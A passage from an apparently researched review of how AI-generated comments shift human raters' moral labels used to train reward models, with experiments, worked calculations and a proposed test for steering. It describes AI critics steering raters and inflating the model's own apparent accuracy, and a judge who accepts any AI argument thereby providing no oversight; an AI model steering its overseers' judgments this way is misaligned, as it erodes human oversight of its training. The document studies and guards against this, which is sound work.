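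If the team collects both verdicts, it has to choose which to train on. The revised label is better when the comment made a factual claim that checks out, such as that doctors don't always recommend the lie. When the comment argued that a promise outweighs comfort, the first label is closer to the rater's own judgment. So the team needs to record what kind of comment each rater saw, and it will be unsure which label to keep when a comment mixes a fact with an argument.

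## Do raters' verdicts converge on the model's own view?

Labeling teams usually collect several ratings of each reply because they assume that different raters make different mistakes and hold different views. If every rater reads the same model's comment on the dementia reply, the comment gives them all the same reason to change their ratings in the same direction. In tasks that resemble moral rating, people's labels have moved a long way toward the suggestions they saw. This shift is a gain if the earlier disagreement came from mistakes that the model corrected, and a loss if it came from views that the model doesn't share.

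### Themes that annotators took from GPT-4

The fullest evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled themes in conversations. The task was subjective but not moral. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends, and the crowdworkers ticked every theme they found in a quote. Five crowdworkers labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

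One group of annotators worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked for each quote, shown as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as answers already highlighted in the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's themes that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
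|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The form of the suggestions made little difference to the majority labels, and annotators found them about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Highlighted answers produced the highest rate of unanimous matches (38%). When the researchers repeated the text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, majorities endorsed 65% of them.

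People probably accepted some doubtful suggestions. In a screenshot of the task, a speaker praises a place for its children's activities and jobs, and GPT-4 suggests the theme "Employers". The list of themes defines this as an employer influencing someone's health decisions, but the quote mentions no health decision. GPT-4 applied this theme to 24 quotes, while the unassisted majority applied it to eight.

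Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions and about 54 seconds without them, although the researchers had predicted that the suggestions would save time. Part of the extra time probably went on rating the suggestions, which only the assisted groups did. Assisted annotators also felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task and the community better. They failed comprehension checks about as often as the others, but the checks were easy and could have missed a small gain in understanding.

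The suggestions may have improved some labels. An annotator who has to look for 20 themes in every quote will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind her of one she would have ticked if she had thought of it. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because its only standard was the judgment of other crowdworkers. The community workers who wrote the list of themes had also labeled quotes from these conversations, and their labels for any quotes the crowdworkers also labeled could have been used to check both groups.

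One theme suggests that annotators did more than copy GPT-4's suggestions. The unassisted majority found "Basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while annotators who saw text suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4 had found it in only 12, so at least seven of the 19 can't have been copied. Perhaps annotators who had seen the theme suggested a few times started to find it on their own. An analyst using the unassisted labels would conclude that evidence seldom influenced people's decisions about vaccination, whereas in the assisted labels it would appear as common a motive as wanting to get back to normal.

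### Scoring a model against labels it helped to produce

The researchers then calculated GPT-4's F1 score using each set of majority labels as the answer key. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the themes in the key and adds few others. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On one theme, trust in community organizations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. GPT-4 had labeled each quote only once, so only the key differed between the two comparisons. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

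This evaluation is circular because GPT-4's suggestions shaped the labels used to grade them. Researchers can create this problem unintentionally, since it arises whenever people approve a model's output and a team stores the approved output as reference data. Islam and Goldwasser's accuracy figure for moral themes in tweets had the same problem.

Agreement among raters also becomes an unreliable sign of label quality. Teams often take high agreement to mean that the task is clear and the labels are sound. This is reasonable when raters work separately, because they are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer by chance. But raters who have all read the same suggestion can agree because it was right or only because they all accepted it.

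Asking a different model to check the labels may not help either. When GPT-4's themes were treated as the correct answers, Llama scored 0.62, higher than either model scored against unassisted people. The two models seem to have interpreted some themes similarly to each other but differently from people. A second model could therefore agree with the first one's labels without being an independent check.

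The same circularity appeared among experts. In the first stage of *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists read four interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two worked without help and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging or removing its topics instead of adding new ones.

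All four specialists then discussed both lists and agreed on 20 final topics. Five of these had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance as well as civil society advocacy. The specialists who had worked alone had considered these five important, and according to the discussion notes, annotators "adamantly" defended including policing and surveillance. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, these topics would probably have been lost without anyone knowing.

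In the second stage, each specialist assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's assignments on the screen and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. GPT-4's precision, the share of its assignments that the specialists also made, rose from 44.0% to 71.4%.

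These specialists did work faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute compared with 96, possibly because their transcripts were long and GPT-4 had already marked the relevant paragraphs. With four people and eight interviews, the exact figures mean little, but the direction matches the larger experiment. This weakens the hope that expertise protects people from a model's suggestions. The specialists who started from GPT-4's list questioned its broad labels at first but later grew more comfortable with them.

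### Five raters who listen to the same adviser

Convergence is easiest to judge where an answer key exists, because we can then calculate what it does to accuracy. Suppose five raters check whether the claim that doctors always recommend the lie is true, along with many claims like it. Each rater is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

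10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

In the next case, all five raters have access to a model that is right on 80% of the claims. On each claim, each rater copies the model's verdict with probability one half and otherwise judges as before. The table shows the results if the raters' own judgment is equally good on every claim.

| | Model right (80% of claims) | Model wrong (20% of claims) | All claims |
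|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One rater who sometimes copies | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| Majority of five working alone | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Majority of five who sometimes copy | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |

Each rater's accuracy improves by five points, but the majority's gets slightly worse. A team that scored its raters individually would conclude that the model helped, even though the labels it trained on had become slightly less accurate. The loss is concentrated on the claims that the model gets wrong, where the team most needs human judgment. On these claims, the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 23.5%.

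Agreement between raters, the usual quality check, would also mislead the team. Two raters working alone give the same verdict on 58% of the claims (0.7² + 0.3²). After they start to copy the model, they agree on 70.5%, even though the majority's accuracy falls.

Hiring more raters makes the problem worse. If 101 raters each copied the model half the time, their majority would nearly always repeat the model's verdict and so be right on about 80% of the claims, whereas a majority of 101 independent raters would almost never be wrong.

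With five raters, the assisted majority is more accurate than the independent majority when the model is right more than about 81.5% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the assisted majority, but the company could get that accuracy by asking the model alone.

### Assistance that made mistakes less alike

The calculation assumes that raters' initial mistakes are independent and that raters copy the model without judging whether it is right. Neither assumption held for the medical trainees in *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and AI assistance improved their group decisions even more than their individual ones.

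In the first of two experiments at a teaching hospital in China, 336 novices judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. The AI marked the suspicious spot, described its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up had confirmed the harmless cases. Some novices had the AI's help only while judging the scans, some only in a workshop beforehand, some both times and some never.

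The researchers then formed every possible group of three raters within each condition and took each group's majority verdict. They compared these verdicts' accuracy with what would be expected if raters' errors were independent, which is 3p² − 2p³ when each rater is right with probability p.

| When novices had AI help | One person | Majority of three | Majority if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
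| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| While judging the scans | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Only in the workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without help, a majority of novices was barely better than one novice, because they tended to misread the same scans. AI help during the task narrowed the gap between the majority and the benchmark from 5.1 points to 2.3. The AI apparently corrected some of the shared mistakes, and the mistakes that remained were more scattered.

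The novices also did not copy the AI blindly. Those who had help only while judging the scans rejected its verdict on 67% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right. The imaginary raters who copied the AI half the time rejected only 35% of the wrong verdicts. The novices could look at the spot the AI had marked and decide for themselves, and the researchers had told them that the AI was sometimes wrong.

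Help in the workshop alone made individuals more accurate, but the gap between the majority and the benchmark grew to 6.4 points. Everyone in the workshop had worked through the same ten cases with the same AI annotations, so they may have learned to notice and overlook the same things. The change is small, but it matters for labeling teams. A team might train new raters on ten sample replies with a model's comments and then have them rate alone, believing this keeps their ratings independent, but the raters could still miss the same things the model misses.

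A second experiment, with 240 other novices, suggests that helping people during real cases carries less of this risk. One group had the AI's help for the first 15 scans and then judged the last 15 alone. On those last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had help. Their majorities were 2.6 points below the benchmark, compared with 5.2 for the people without help.

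These results are the best evidence that advice from a single model can make a group's mistakes more varied. They probably apply to the parts of moral rating that raters can check. If most raters miss the mother's request, a comment pointing it out could correct that shared mistake. We can infer much less from them about how to weigh the request, which raters can't check.

### A split that turns into a consensus

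Without an answer key, convergence can't make the majority more or less accurate, but it changes what a reward model learns. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters would prefer the reply without the lie and 40 would prefer the reply that advises saying he is at work. Both groups know the facts and have thought about the request. All 100 then read a comment that favors the reply without the lie, and half of the raters on each side adopt its verdict. The 60 keep their preference and 20 of the 40 switch, so the split becomes 80 to 20.

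The reward gap between the replies grows from 0.41 to ln(80/20), about 1.39, so the reward model learns a strong consensus that the raters never had. If the comment had favored the lie, 30 of the 60 would have switched, making the split 30 to 70 and the reward gap about −0.85. The model would then learn the opposite preference from the same 100 people.

Half is a high estimate for the share of raters who adopt the verdict, but it has some basis. Verdicts on the bridge dilemma differed by 54 percentage points depending on which side ChatGPT's bare advice took, as they would if 54% of people adopted the advice. Comments on ordinary replies would probably move fewer people. But even if only one rater in ten adopts the comment's verdict, the split becomes 64 to 36 and the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.58.

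Taking majority votes from small panels hides the minority further. If a team draws five raters at random from the 60/40 population, the minority's preference wins about 32% of the time. At 80/20, it wins about 6%. Across many replies that raise the same question, a view that 40% of people hold would almost disappear from the final labels. Unanimous panels, which a team might take as proof that a question is settled, would rise from 9% to 33% of panels.

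The evaluation is circular here too. The critic's verdict matches 60% of raters' labels before they read its comment and 80% afterwards, so the critic seems to have become better at predicting human judgment. A reward model that always predicts the more popular verdict improves by the same amount if the team tests it on labels from raters who also saw the comments.

### When convergence removes noise

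Some disagreement among raters is not worth preserving. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's suggestions mostly removed noise when people labeled videos. Their 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal, where "abnormal" meant a crime, an accident or a catastrophe. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed the segments. Six people labeled each video, three with proposals and three without.

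Most volunteers (72%) worked faster with the proposals. Agreement among annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Individuals' assisted and unassisted labels were about equally close to the consensus of all six people who had labeled the video (0.64 and 0.63). The researchers concluded that the proposals had reduced random variation without changing what people saw in the videos.

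That is plausible, since two people can easily disagree by a few seconds about when a fight begins without caring about the difference. But the comparison doesn't establish it, because half of the annotators behind the consensus had seen the proposals. If three assisted annotators accept the model's starting point and the other three each choose their own, the model's gets the most votes. A consensus of only the unassisted annotators would have been a better standard.

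Another measure has a similar weakness. The assisted segments were more coherent in 25 of the 30 videos, based on an image model's measure of how similar the frames in a segment are. The researchers acknowledge that this model belongs to the same family as the one that proposed the segments, so it would tend to score those segments higher. They present the measure only as evidence of standardization.

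Moral ratings do contain noise of this sort. Two raters with the same opinion of the dementia reply may give it a 2 and a 3 because they use the scale differently, and some of Ghafouri and colleagues' raters contradicted themselves about the same reply. A comment that gives everyone the same starting point would reduce this scatter, but it could also move the average. If ten raters working alone scatter around 3.5 and ten who read "2 out of 5" cluster around 2.5, the second group agrees more, but its average is a full point lower. Reducing noise should narrow the spread without moving the average, unless the comment has also corrected a mistake.

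To tell whether a shift in the typical verdict is a correction, we need to know why raters disagreed. Suppose six of ten raters prefer the reply without the lie and four prefer the reply with it. Two of the four prefer it because they skimmed past the mother's request, and the other two because they think her illness has changed what the family owes her.

A comment that only mentions the request might win over the two raters who skimmed, making the split 8 to 2. This is an improvement, because those two now hold the view they would have reached by reading carefully, and the two who had considered the request still disagree. A comment that insists the request settles the matter might instead persuade the two who had considered it, while the skimmers keep their first impression. The split would again be 8 to 2, but the labels would have lost the only two dissenting votes based on an argument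 and kept the two based on an oversight.

Both outcomes look the same in the data as the example in which half of all raters copied the model, so a rise in agreement can't show whether the labels improved. In the cancer experiment, the answer key showed whether they had. On an item where people's values differ, the best sign of improvement is that raters who already knew what the comment told them keep their verdicts.

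### Would varied comments keep raters apart?

If raters' verdicts converge because everyone reads the same text, showing different raters different text should reduce the convergence. Two experiments on writing support this.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) builds on a 2024 experiment in which AI plot ideas made people's short stories more alike. Every idea in that experiment came from the same prompt, whereas Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o write ideas as ten invented people with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, ideas from different personas averaged 82.9, compared with 91.0 for ideas from the original prompt.

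In a follow-up study, 97 people wrote a short story with no AI ideas, the option of one, or the option of up to five. The stories were about equally similar to one another in all three groups (90.6, 90.1 and 90.2), so the loss of variety in the earlier study didn't recur. One analysis found that stories in the one-idea group were significantly less alike than the unassisted ones, but a more cautious analysis didn't confirm this. The researchers estimated that their small study had only a 55% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so it can't rule out a modest loss of variety.

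In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about essays. They compared 247 people who wrote with no AI, with one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both assistants in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The similarity of the writers' ideas (where 1 means identical) was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant but small, and the difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Writers with two assistants reported feeling overwhelmed or confused more often.

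Variety for its own sake is less clearly valuable in a set of moral labels than in a collection of stories. A labeling team wants the labels to reflect only the raters' real disagreements. If ten raters each read a different comment, some of their disagreement will come from the comments, and it will look just like a difference in values.

The earlier calculation shows how large this effect could be. If s is the share of raters who would choose a reply on their own, c is the share who adopt the verdict of the comment they read, and m is the share of comments that favor that reply, then

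share after comments = (1 − c) × s + c × m

The table applies this to the two dementia replies, with s at 60% and c at one half.

| Comments that favor the reply without the lie | Raters who choose it | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No comments shown | 60% | 0.41 |
| All | 80% | 1.39 |
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 |

An even mix of comments does much less damage than a one-sided set, but it still makes raters look more divided than they are. It would do more harm on a question where nearly everyone agrees. If all 100 raters rejected a reply that mocked the mother, and half of the comments defended it, 25 of them would end up in favor by the same arithmetic.

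Personas would also add only the views that the model can generate. Wan and Kalman's model proposed the traits on which the ten personas differed and then wrote their profiles. A model that underweights promises might create ten personas from ten cultures who all underweight them too.

In the table, only a 60/40 mix of comments leaves the split unchanged. To choose that mix, the team would first have to know how raters split without reading any comments.

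## How can a labeling team tell whether the comments helped or steered?

A team could test AI comments before adding them to its labeling interface. The basis of the test is to have some raters label without comments, which shows how raters split on their own, and compare them with raters who read comments. Nobody seems to have run the whole test on moral ratings, although researchers have used most of its parts separately.

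The test uses two sets of replies. In the checkable set, some replies contain a planted flaw, so the team can count how many raters find it. The contested set contains replies that careful raters disagree about even when they know the facts. These replies have no flaw to find, so the team checks whether raters' verdicts follow whichever side the comments take.

### Setting up the test

The sizes here are only examples.

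1. **Write the checkable set.** A writer takes 100 sound replies, plants one flaw in half of them and notes what it is, as the writers of misleading summaries did for Saunders and colleagues. One flaw might be the false claim that doctors always recommend the lie. Another might be advice to look through the wedding album, when the user has written that photographs of her father upset her mother.
2. **Choose the contested set.** Experienced raters discuss a pool of replies with all the facts in front of them, and the team keeps 30 on which they still disagree. Every rater in the test sees the same facts, so comments on this set can argue only about how much each fact matters.
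3. **Prepare the comments.** For each contested reply, the team collects the considerations its model would normally offer, a set slanted the opposite way, and a balanced set. Someone who isn't rating records which verdict the model's own considerations favor. For the checkable set, the team uses the model's normal comments but replaces 20 of them with wrong ones. Ten of these vouch for a planted flaw and ten allege a flaw in a sound reply.
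4. **Divide the raters.** The team randomly assigns 160 people to four groups of 40. One group sees no comments. The others see the model's own considerations, the opposite ones or the balanced ones on the contested set, and identical comments on the checkable set.
5. **Collect some first verdicts.** In each group with comments, half of the raters score every reply before they see the comment and may then revise the score.
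6. **Set limits in advance.** The team writes down how much steering it will tolerate, and how much help it expects, before it looks at any results.

All raters write a short reason for every score, whether or not they agree with the comment. The team counts a flaw as caught only if the rater names it in the reason, because a low score alone could have another cause. It keeps labels from the test out of the training data because some of the comments are deliberately wrong or slanted.

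The people who see no comments should never have worked with them before, because earlier assistance can change later unassisted ratings. A waiting period may not be enough. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the deontological chatbot's effect had partly faded two weeks after the conversations, but the utilitarian chatbot's effect had not declined significantly. Their second experiment is the closest precedent for the four groups, since it compared two chatbots with opposed moral theories and a group that judged alone. It had no balanced group and no items with a known flaw, so it could measure whether the chatbots influenced people's judgments but not whether they improved them.

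Experiments on AI advice usually ask people for a verdict before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them did this. The labeling test asks only half of the raters for a first verdict, because committing to a score can change how someone responds to a comment. If the two halves end up with different labels, the team learns how much asking for a first verdict affects labels in its own interface.

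*SciPaths* (2026) presents a dataset that traces which earlier contributions made a scientific advance possible. It reports a much smaller check, comparing annotators who used language models with two who didn't. The assisted annotators drafted their own answers before consulting a model. Average agreement between pairs of annotators on identifying the contributions ranged from 69.3% to 78.1% and was similar for assisted and unassisted pairs, so the researchers allowed optional assistance. This is a useful first check, but annotators can agree equally often and still miss the same things, and the pilot had no planted flaws or slanted comments to reveal this.

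### Five measures and a worked example

Three of the measures come from the checkable set:

gain in flaws caught = share of planted flaws caught with comments − share caught without comments

extra false alarms = share of sound replies wrongly flagged with comments − share wrongly flagged without comments

over-reliance = accuracy without comments − accuracy with wrong comments, on the same replies

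The team calculates the gain and the false alarms on the 80 replies with normal comments, and over-reliance on the 20 replies with wrong comments. Accuracy there means catching the flaw in a flawed reply and not flagging a sound one.

The other two measures come from the contested set, where a rater "condemns" a reply if she scores it 1 or 2:

steering = share condemning the reply when comments argue against it − share condemning it when comments argue for it

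change in disagreement = chance that two raters give different verdicts with the model's comments − the same chance without comments

If a share p of raters condemns a reply, the chance that two of them differ is 2p(1 − p).

The table shows the share of raters who condemn the contested replies, using invented numbers. The model's own considerations are against 20 of the replies and in favor of the other 10.

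| Contested replies | No comments | Model's own | Opposite slant | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the model argues against | 46% | 60% | 34% | 51% |
| 10 that the model argues for | 48% | 38% | 58% | 45% |

On the 20 replies, steering is 60 − 34 = 26 points. On the other 10, the opposite comments are the ones against the reply, so steering is 58 − 38 = 20 points. The average across all 30 is (20 × 26 + 10 × 20) / 30 = 24 points.

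Here are all five results, with the disagreement figures calculated as if every reply in a row split the same way. The limits are invented too.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in flaws caught | 62% − 41% = 21 points | At least 10 | Pass |
| Extra false alarms | 14% − 10% = 4 points | At most 5 | Pass |
| Over-reliance | 64% − 61% = 3 points | At most 5 | Pass |
| Steering | 59% − 35% = 24 points | At most 10 | **Fail** |
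| Change in disagreement | 48% − 50% = −2 points | A fall of at most 5 | Pass |

This pipeline helps raters find flaws and also moves their moral verdicts toward whichever side the comments take.

The team could have missed the steering if it hadn't also shown raters comments with the opposite slant. Across all 30 replies, 53% of ratings condemn the reply with the model's own comments, compared with 47% without comments. The effect looks mild because the comments pushed verdicts up on some replies and down on others, and these shifts partly cancelled. The disagreement measure also misses the steering, because raters are split nearly evenly both at 46% and at 60%.

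Everyone had the same facts, but raters may still have learned something from a slanted comment if it gave a reason they hadn't thought of. The balanced group helps separate learning from steering, because its raters read reasons for both verdicts. On the 20 replies, 51% of them condemned the reply, 9 points below the group that read only the model's side. So at least part of the movement in the one-sided group came from what its comments left out. The balanced comments weren't neutral either, since they moved verdicts about 4 points toward the side the model favors.

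How much the comments help with detection also depends on how common flaws are in real work. If 30 of every 100 replies have a checkable flaw, the comments lead to about 6.3 more catches (30 × 0.21) and 2.8 more false alarms (70 × 0.04). If only 10 do, there are 2.1 more catches and 3.6 more false alarms. In that case, the team might prefer to show comments only on replies that are more likely to be flawed.

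Small tests can't show that steering is absent. With 1,200 contested ratings in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, and it is wider in practice because some raters are stricter than others on every reply. A pipeline should pass only if the whole margin lies below the limit. A measured steering of 8 points would not pass a limit of 10, because the true figure could be about 12.

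### How far a rater moves

For raters who gave a first verdict, the team can also calculate the weight of advice, a common measure in research on advice. It is the share of the distance from the first score to the suggested score that a rater moves. It needs no answer key, so it works on contested replies, but it can't show whether the rater was right to move.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people who made numerical estimates, received someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. When the description was neutral, they also moved further on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, so raters may be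 especially open to influence on moral questions. Because the description alone changed how far people moved, a team should test its comments with the same description of their source that raters will see later.

The measured weight also depends on how a team averages it. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight people gave a company's AI was 0.38 when the researchers averaged each person's rounds and then averaged across people. It was 0.65 in a pooled calculation, which counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast. A team that chose between these methods after seeing the results could make the influence of the same comments look mild or dominant.

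An average can also hide very different behavior, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. Suppose ten raters give the dementia reply a 4 and then read a suggested 2. If all ten move to 3, the average weight is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if five stay at 4 and five adopt the 2. The first group still agrees, one point lower, while the comment has split the second, so the team should look at the whole spread of scores.

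The measure doesn't work when a rater already agrees with the advice, because the distance to the suggestion is zero. This happens often with yes-or-no labels. In a pre-study with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed a decision after advice that matched it, so the researchers showed advice only when it differed. A moral labeling team would have to do something similar, or report how many of the raters who initially disagreed with the comment switched. Considerations don't suggest a score, so the team could use the score the model would have given, without showing it to raters.

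### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates that separate useful movement from harmful movement:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, got correct advice and switched to it / all cases where the person was wrong and got correct advice

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, got wrong advice and kept her answer / all cases where the person was right and got wrong advice

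Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of advice would score 1 on both. They require a first verdict and an answer key. They leave out cases where the adviser and the person agreed at the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice.

The researchers tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judged each review, saw an AI's verdict and then judged the review again. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

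| | AI verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to good advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against bad advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Without highlighting, people switched their answers 29.6% of the time when the AI was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that people mostly kept their answers whether or not the advice was right, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases in which people kept their answers against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognize it. With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. A team should therefore report both how often raters switch when the advice is right and how often they keep their answers when it is wrong, because a rater who never changes her mind scores a perfect 1 on the second measure.

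These rates also differ from simpler counts of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments used what they call the traditional view, which counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. In the invented example, that count would give 39%, although 36% of the answers were wrong without any comment.

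### Does the procedure favor the truthful adviser?

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the judge's accuracy is a poor way to compare oversight methods. A judge who accepts whatever the AI tells her will have high accuracy if the AI happens to be truthful, even though she is providing no oversight.

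Their alternative is the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If she assigns 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, her score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who accepts every argument assigns 1 in both runs and scores zero, because her judgments reward an AI equally for arguing for either answer.

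The researchers tested the measure on 100 school math problems, using a related scoring rule and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge scored 1.24 working alone, 1.37 to 1.42 with debates, 1.23 after reading a single argument, and only 0.28 to 0.37 when questioning a single adviser. Because the judge was an AI and the deception was simulated, we can learn little about human raters from these figures.

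A labeling team could still use agent score difference on its checkable set by showing some raters a truthful comment about each reply and others a false one. The test uses steering on the contested set because neither comment there is the truthful one. A rater who believes every comment would have an agent score difference of zero on checkable replies and steering of 100 points on contested ones.

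| Measure | Needs an answer key | Needs a first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in flaws caught, extra false alarms, over-reliance | Yes | No |
| Steering, change in disagreement | No | No |
| Weight of advice | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Agent score difference | Yes | No |

### What a team can do after a failing result

The pipeline in the example gives the team a reason to keep some comments and drop others. Nobody seems to have tested any of the four obvious changes on moral ratings, but three have some support from related tasks.

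A team can limit comments to checkable flaws. Experiments with summaries and code have tested the benefit of comments on flaws of this kind, but separating factual comments from moral judgments is untested. Someone has to decide that "doctors don't always recommend this" may appear and "her old request matters more" may not, and many comments contain a bit of both. If a model does the sorting, people should check a sample, because the model may label as fact its own moral judgments that it treats as obvious.

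**Showing evidence without verdicts** worked in the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, although the benefit shrank once raters had more practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a related pattern. People who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions said they relied less on the AI, while people who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at its evidence. For the dementia reply, the evidence would be passages from care guidance and the line about the mother's request. The choice could still favor one side, so the steering test should include the selected passages.

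**It may help to draw considerations from several sources.** *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier findings that conflict between advisers can reduce blind trust in any one of them, and that several independent pieces of advice particularly help accuracy. Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions among the interventions that improved reliance. These results come from tasks with answer keys.

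Showing raters more sources may not help them keep more of their own view. In the forecasting experiment, people who saw two AI recommendations put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on a personal AI. By the pooled calculation, people who saw only the company's AI put about the same weight on their own forecast (1 − 0.65 = 0.35). The second AI reduced the weight on the first but did not increase the weight on people's own forecasts. Two models that both favor honesty over comfort could together influence a moral rating as much as one does. People with different moral views would be a better second source than another model, but they would cost more.

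**A labeling team should store assisted and unassisted labels separately.** *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labeled what short texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, shows that this is practical. Its annotators saw the model's answers only after making their own first judgments. The answers revealed some labels they had overlooked, such as one for an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", and the team could identify these as omissions because it had kept the first judgments. Separate records also matter because *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that GPT-4 scored much higher against labels that its own suggestions had shaped.

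Keeping separate records of first and revised labels doesn't reduce steering, but it lets a team choose between them based on the kind of comment the rater saw. The team could also keep labels from people who have never seen comments and use only those to evaluate the critic. No one has tested whether a chatbot trained on a mixture of first and revised labels gives better moral advice than one trained only on unassisted labels.
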